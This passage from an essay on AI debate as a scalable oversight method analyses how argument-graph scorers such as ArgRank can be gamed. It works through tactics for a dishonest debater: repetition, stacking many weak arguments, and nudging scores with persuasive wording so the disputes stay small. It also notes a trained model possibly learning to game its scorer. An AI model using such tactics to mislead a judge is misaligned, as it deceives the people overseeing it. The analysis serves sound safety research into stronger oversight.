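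When the team rearranged the sentences into odd but equally valid forms, such as a dog that barks only when there is no intruder, models of every size performed at about chance. This suggests that even the better result came from responding to whether the sentences fitted common sense, not from logic. These were small models, with at most 304 million parameters, so larger ones may well do better. But a scorer that measures plausibility instead of support is a serious problem for oversight, because a dishonest debater's main skill may be sounding plausible.

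ArgRank also rewards repetition. Suppose one side makes the same point three times in different words, the other makes three unrelated points, and neither addresses the other's points. The repeated statements support one another fully, and every other link is neutral. With PageRank's usual settings, the repetitive side gets about 57% of the score. Website owners once exploited PageRank in much the same way, by building groups of pages that linked to one another.

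The team trained a language model, DebateGPT, to win debates against itself, with ArgRank picking the winners. The trained version beat the original in 59% of 64 debates. If the two were equally good, the trained version would still do at least this well about one time in twelve. If ArgRank also picked the winners of these 64 debates, the trained version may have won more often only because it had learned to score well with ArgRank.

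### Checking the graph

None of these studies tests whether a graph helps a weak judge decide between stronger debaters, which is the role it would need to play in AI debate. Freedman and colleagues compare their system with models that answer alone, and Bricman and colleagues compare theirs with human opinion.

*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by using formal tools in full debates. The system labels past arguments by scheme and retrieves suitable ones for its next speech. It rewrites the opponent's claims in a logic-like notation, such as "Cause(A, B)", and looks for contradictions. When 20 experienced debaters compared speeches, they preferred the system's in more than 75% of cases. But the study measures how well the system debates, not whether a judge reaches the right answer, and a dishonest debater could use the same tools. A language model translates the claims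 and finds the flaws, with no theorem prover to check its work.

A useful experiment would give three groups of judges the same debates on questions with known answers. One group would read the transcript, another would read it alongside a graph, and the last would rate the individual arguments and leave the verdict to the program. It should also include debaters trained against each method, because a scoring rule that handles unintentional mistakes may fail when debaters try to exploit it.

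The program would resist some forms of manipulation, because bold type, jargon and speaking order cannot affect the calculation once the graph and scores are fixed. They can still affect the person or model that assigns the scores, so the judge's weaknesses may reappear at that earlier stage.

The formula also creates new opportunities for the dishonest side. Suppose the honest side has one attacking argument of strength 0.75, and the dishonest side has only supporting arguments of strength 0.2. If the claim starts at 0.5, the side with the higher combined strength wins. Five of the weak arguments combine to 0.67 and lose, but seven combine to 0.79 and win. The seven could even be versions of the same point, unless the system recognises the repetition. That requires judging how similar two arguments are, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.441 on an ArgBench test of this task.

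Limiting the number of arguments would prevent this. Freedman and colleagues already set the size of their graphs in advance. But a tight limit has the same problem as a short debate, because an honest debater may need many pieces of evidence to make its case.

Another safeguard is to let debaters dispute the graph. If one side thinks an arrow or a score is wrong, the debaters could argue about it and the judge could rule on that point alone. The judge would still not have to check everything, which is the main benefit of AI debate. This safeguard should work well against a single large mistake, such as a decisive objection scored at 0.05.

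It works less well against many small ones. Suppose each side can make up to five arguments, and persuasive wording raises the score of each of the dishonest side's five weak arguments from 0.2 to 0.3. Their combined strength rises from 0.67 to 0.83, and the dishonest side wins. No single score looks clearly wrong, and to reverse the result the honest side would have to win three disputes, each over a difference of 0.1 in a number that has no precise meaning.
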